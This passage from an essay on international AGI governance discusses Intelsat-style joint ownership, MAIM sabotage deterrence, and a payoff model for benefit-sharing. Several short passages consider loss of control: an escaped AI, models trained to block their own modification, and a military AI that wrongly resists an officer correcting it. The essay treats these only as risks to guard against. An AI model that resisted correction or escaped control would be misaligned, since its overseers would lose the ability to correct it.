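Part-owners of a joint project can vote on how it uses the technology, unlike those who only receive a share of its profits. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) examines Intelsat, which ran the world's communications satellites. The United States could have launched the satellites alone, but it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union in developing countries. It also needed other countries to build ground stations and reserve radio frequencies. In 1964 it signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Members invested capital and received satellite service, a return on their investment and access to the technical information.

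Each country's votes depended on its expected use of the system. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5% between them, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans. For some of these decisions, the extra share needed fell to 8.5% after 60 days, so the Europeans could delay them but not block them.

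In return for these favourable terms, the United States promised to negotiate a permanent agreement later. That agreement took effect in 1973, limited the American share to 40%, and began to transfer management from an American company to Intelsat. By then the satellites had covered every continent for about four years.

Intelsat shows that a leader will sometimes share control of a valuable technology with its allies. It is much weaker evidence that a leader would share control with rivals, because the United States avoided negotiating through the United Nations, partly for fear that the Soviet Union would cause delays. The Soviets later set up a smaller network of their own. The comparison with AI is also limited because armed forces kept separate satellites, whereas the same AI might serve both a bank and an army.

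Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts the scheme to AI. Nine founding members would ban the most advanced training outside the project and hire companies to do the work inside it. They would be the United States, four other English-speaking countries, and four countries essential for making chips. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as which goals to train into the AI or whether to release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

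The project would set aside 10% of its shares for countries that stopped training frontier models. These countries could also use its AI through a restricted service and would receive a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that kept training such models would lose AI-related trade. China could join, but not as a founder, because the proposal assumes the United States would not accept it as one.

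If AI turns out to be very hard to control, the project could make matters worse, since it would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. The project would speed up development to gain a lead long enough to pause when necessary. But the lead would be over China, which might speed up its own work, steal the weights or attack the project if it considered the shares a poor substitute for independence. The founders could also disagree for longer than Intelsat's did. The United States depends on companies in Taiwan and the Netherlands for essential parts of the chip supply, so its partners have more bargaining power than they had in 1964.

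### Promises that have to survive victory

A leader can promise to share power after it wins, but that promise may be unenforceable. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could do before becoming dominant that would bind it afterwards, because pressure from other countries would no longer work.

One option is for American developers to build the promise into the AI by training their models never to help overthrow a foreign government, and to block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. Delaney doubts that the United States would accept such a strict limit. China would also need proof that the model had the rule and that later training could not remove it. And if the developers made a mistake, a model that blocked attempts to change it would be very hard to correct, so this safeguard against domination could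 cause a loss of control.

Another option is to hand over some control at the start. In Forethought's 2026 proposal, leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres. Each founding country would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and two-thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model. These arrangements are more convincing than a promise, but the United States would host half the data centres and might seize them and disable the switches. Forethought's study of Intelsat does not settle whether anyone could enforce commitments on a member that had gained a decisive advantage.

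A promise is easier to believe if the leader would want to keep it anyway. Delaney points out that even a dominant United States might lose more than it gained by crushing China. It would give up trade, divert resources from its own growth and risk its cities if some Chinese nuclear weapons survived. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) are less hopeful. They argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that American assurances about superintelligence would not reassure Russia. A government whose survival depends on a rival's good sense will probably look for other protection.

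### Safeguards against power grabs

Sharing among countries doesn't prevent a small group from taking over one of them. Rose Hadshar, in the interview with Qureshi, prefers safeguards that help people notice what is happening and respond. Legislatures, courts and investigative journalists, as well as the executive, would get the best AI systems. The public would have AI tools for forecasting and checking facts. Companies and governments would have to disclose what their systems could do and what deals they had made.

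These measures work because a court can't check an administration whose actions it can no longer keep up with. They complement narrower ones, such as audits for secret loyalties. Legislators could also require several officials to approve any change to a military AI's instructions, and developers could train that AI to refuse illegal orders. Developers would need to design these refusals carefully, because an AI that wrongly judges an order illegal might resist an officer trying to correct it.

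If the greater danger is loss of control, giving courts and legislatures better tools does little harm, and people who can investigate a coup may also be able to investigate an escaped system. Hadshar's suggestion of spreading computing power more widely is riskier. It would make it harder for one group to pull far ahead, but would also create more developers who might race or make a serious mistake.

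### Deterrence by sabotage

Countries can also threaten a rival's project instead of asking for a share in it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call their version of this strategy mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. They expect states to sabotage any rival project that threatens to produce a superintelligence. Attacks would escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to missile strikes on data centres, and finally to broader hostilities. Hendrycks's example of a red line is a fleet of thousands of AIs doing AI research with no people involved.

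The proposal addresses both kinds of problem, because a country has a reason to stop a rival's superintelligence whether it expects the rival to use the system for conquest or to lose control of it.

The earlier prisoner's dilemma shows how strong the threat of sabotage has to be to deter racing. Racing alone was worth 0.90 and mutual restraint 0.70. If sabotage only puts the racer back to 0.70, the racer has nothing to lose by trying, however often sabotage succeeds. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) raises this objection, arguing that a country loses essentially as much by giving up a programme as by having it sabotaged. If a sabotaged racer also loses 0.3 through damage and wasted investment, sabotage must succeed more than 40% of the time to deter racing. If it succeeds only 20% of the time, it has to leave the racer worse off than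 a disaster would.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) questions whether sabotage would succeed so often. If a training run goes wrong, developers can go back to the last good copy of the model. The Stuxnet computer worm probably damaged only 11% of the Iranian nuclear centrifuges it could have reached. In exercises where people played the American and Chinese governments, sabotage slowed both sides but never stopped them. If sabotage isn't enough, a state that wants to stop a rival would have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which would bring it closer to war.

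MIRI also thinks the red line comes too late and is too vague. AI speeds up research gradually, so a country could approach full automation in steps too small to justify an attack. States are supposed to threaten sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they may not know when to carry out the sabotage. MIRI would set the line earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering huge numbers of them in one place, and would combine threats with an offer to share the benefits.

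Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most forecasts, automated research takes months or years to produce a superintelligence, which is long enough to react. They also think a vague threshold can deter. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and nobody has tested how devastating it would have to be. A rival that protects its project at great expense and refuses to negotiate has at least slowed itself down and revealed its intentions.

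They are right that many of these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. But protected data centres are a serious weakness in the plan. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only missile strikes would be left, which would be dangerously unstable. Supporters of MAIM therefore want projects to remain somewhat vulnerable, but this could also let in the thieves and terrorists both governments want to keep out.

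Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that China would then delay the American project by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down after that. The chance of all three happening is about 25%. These figures are one person's judgement, but they show how a plan that depends on several plausible steps can still be likely to fail.

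Researchers at RAND prefer less threatening approaches. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that a country well prepared for AI accidents would also compete better because it would keep more of the technology's benefits.

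Resilience helps whether the attacker is a foreign government or an escaped AI, and it needs no treaty. It is less useful against an AI or a country powerful enough to overcome every defence, and a government that felt well protected might take more risks.

### Paying a rival to slow down

A leader that wants more time for safety could offer its rival a guaranteed share of the benefits in return for a verified slowdown. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader has a 70% chance of finishing first, that each side has an enmity of 0.8, and that racing carries a 30% chance of disaster. Racing is then worth 0.53 to the leader and 0.31 to the rival.

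If both slow down, the chance of disaster falls to 10%, but the leader is certain to finish first. Slowing down is worth 0.90 to the leader and only 0.18 to the rival, which would rather race. The leader then offers a share of its prize, and the rival gains whatever the leader gives up.

| Share offered | Leader's payoff | Rival's payoff | What the rival gains by winning instead of losing | Chance of detection needed to deter cheating |
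|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.8 | No deal |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.6 | 71% |
| 30% | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 35% |
| 40% | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.4 | 8% |

Any share between about 14% and 41% makes both the leader and the rival better off than racing. With a share of 30%, losing safely is worth 0.5 to the rival instead of 0.2, so it gains much less by winning alone. Victory is worth 0.7 to the leader instead of 1, so the leader also has less reason to hurry.

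The last column assumes that a rival racing in secret has an even chance of winning and brings the chance of disaster back to 30%. If inspectors catch the rival, the open race resumes. Raising the share from 20% to 40% lowers the required detection rate from 71% to 8%, so a generous offer can make up for poor inspections.

The offer fails if the rival doesn't expect the leader to pay. If the leader offers a 30% share, the rival must believe there is at least a 47% chance of being paid. If it believes the chance is below 35%, no share the leader could afford is enough. Inspecting data centres doesn't solve this, because the leader is most tempted to break its promise after it has won. Paying in instalments during the slowdown would help, preferably in money, since a rival paid in chips could use them to catch up.

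Hatred or fear can also make a rival demand too large a share. If the rival's enmity is 1.2, it needs a share of at least 32%, and above about 1.4 it wants more than the leader will give. The leader has the same problem if it offers money to a government that mainly wants independence. A rival that valued the share at only a third of what the leader lost by giving it up would reject every offer the leader was willing to make.

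Disagreement about the danger is less of an obstacle. If only the rival thinks AI is perfectly safe, it will want at least 24%, and the leader is still willing to give that much. But if the leader thinks so too, 24% is also the most it will give, and neither side gains from a deal, because all the gains in this example come from reducing the shared danger.

Two governments that agree to share the benefits of AI could still use their joint lead to dominate other countries or their own citizens. An offer to share with a rival therefore doesn't replace safeguards on what the winner can do.

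### Interventions by problem

The entries below describe likely effects, and several depend on details such as who enforces a rule or who receives a payment.

| Where it fits | Intervention | Effect on the risk of losing control | Effect on the contest for power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared risk, with doubt about the danger | Public demonstrations | Reduces it if people become more cautious | May advertise AI as a weapon |
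| Shared risk, with doubt about the danger | Scientific assessments | Reduces it if governments act on them | Little |
| Shared risk, with costly precautions | Cheaper safety methods | Reduces it if something limits speed | May make winning more valuable |
| Shared risk, with poor information | Incident channels | Reduces it if governments report early | Little, unless reports expose weaknesses |
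| Mistrust | Verified mutual restraint | Reduces it while both sides comply | May preserve the leader's advantage |
| Distributive conflict | Benefit-sharing and windfall payments | Reduces it by making defeat easier to accept | Eases it if the winner pays |
| Distributive conflict, mainly among allies | Joint ownership like Intelsat's | Fewer racers, but larger training runs | Shares power among members and may alarm outsiders |
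| Power concentration | Advanced AI for courts, legislatures and journalists | Little, or a small reduction | Makes seizing power harder |
| Both, if the threat is credible | Deterrence by sabotage | May slow dangerous projects | May prevent domination or start a war |
| Either diagnosis | Research on verification | Makes safety agreements easier to enforce | Makes promises of restraint easier to believe |
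| Either diagnosis | Outside inspectors with the right to publish | Exposes weak safeguards | Makes secret advantages harder to keep |
| Either diagnosis | Resilience to attacks and accidents | Limits the damage from smaller failures | Makes attacks less rewarding |
| Helps one, may harm the other | Better intent alignment | Reduces it | Gives a would-be dictator a more useful tool |
| Helps one, may harm the other | One centralised project | Reduces it by ending the race | Concentrates power in whoever runs the project |
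| Helps one, may harm the other | Emergency shutdown powers | Reduces it if officials can act in time | Gives officials power over companies |
| Helps one, may harm the other | Wider access to computing power | Increases it by adding developers | Makes it harder for one group to dominate |
| Helps one, may harm the other | Export controls on chips | Reduces it only if the leader uses the time for safety | Strengthens the leader and antagonises the rival |
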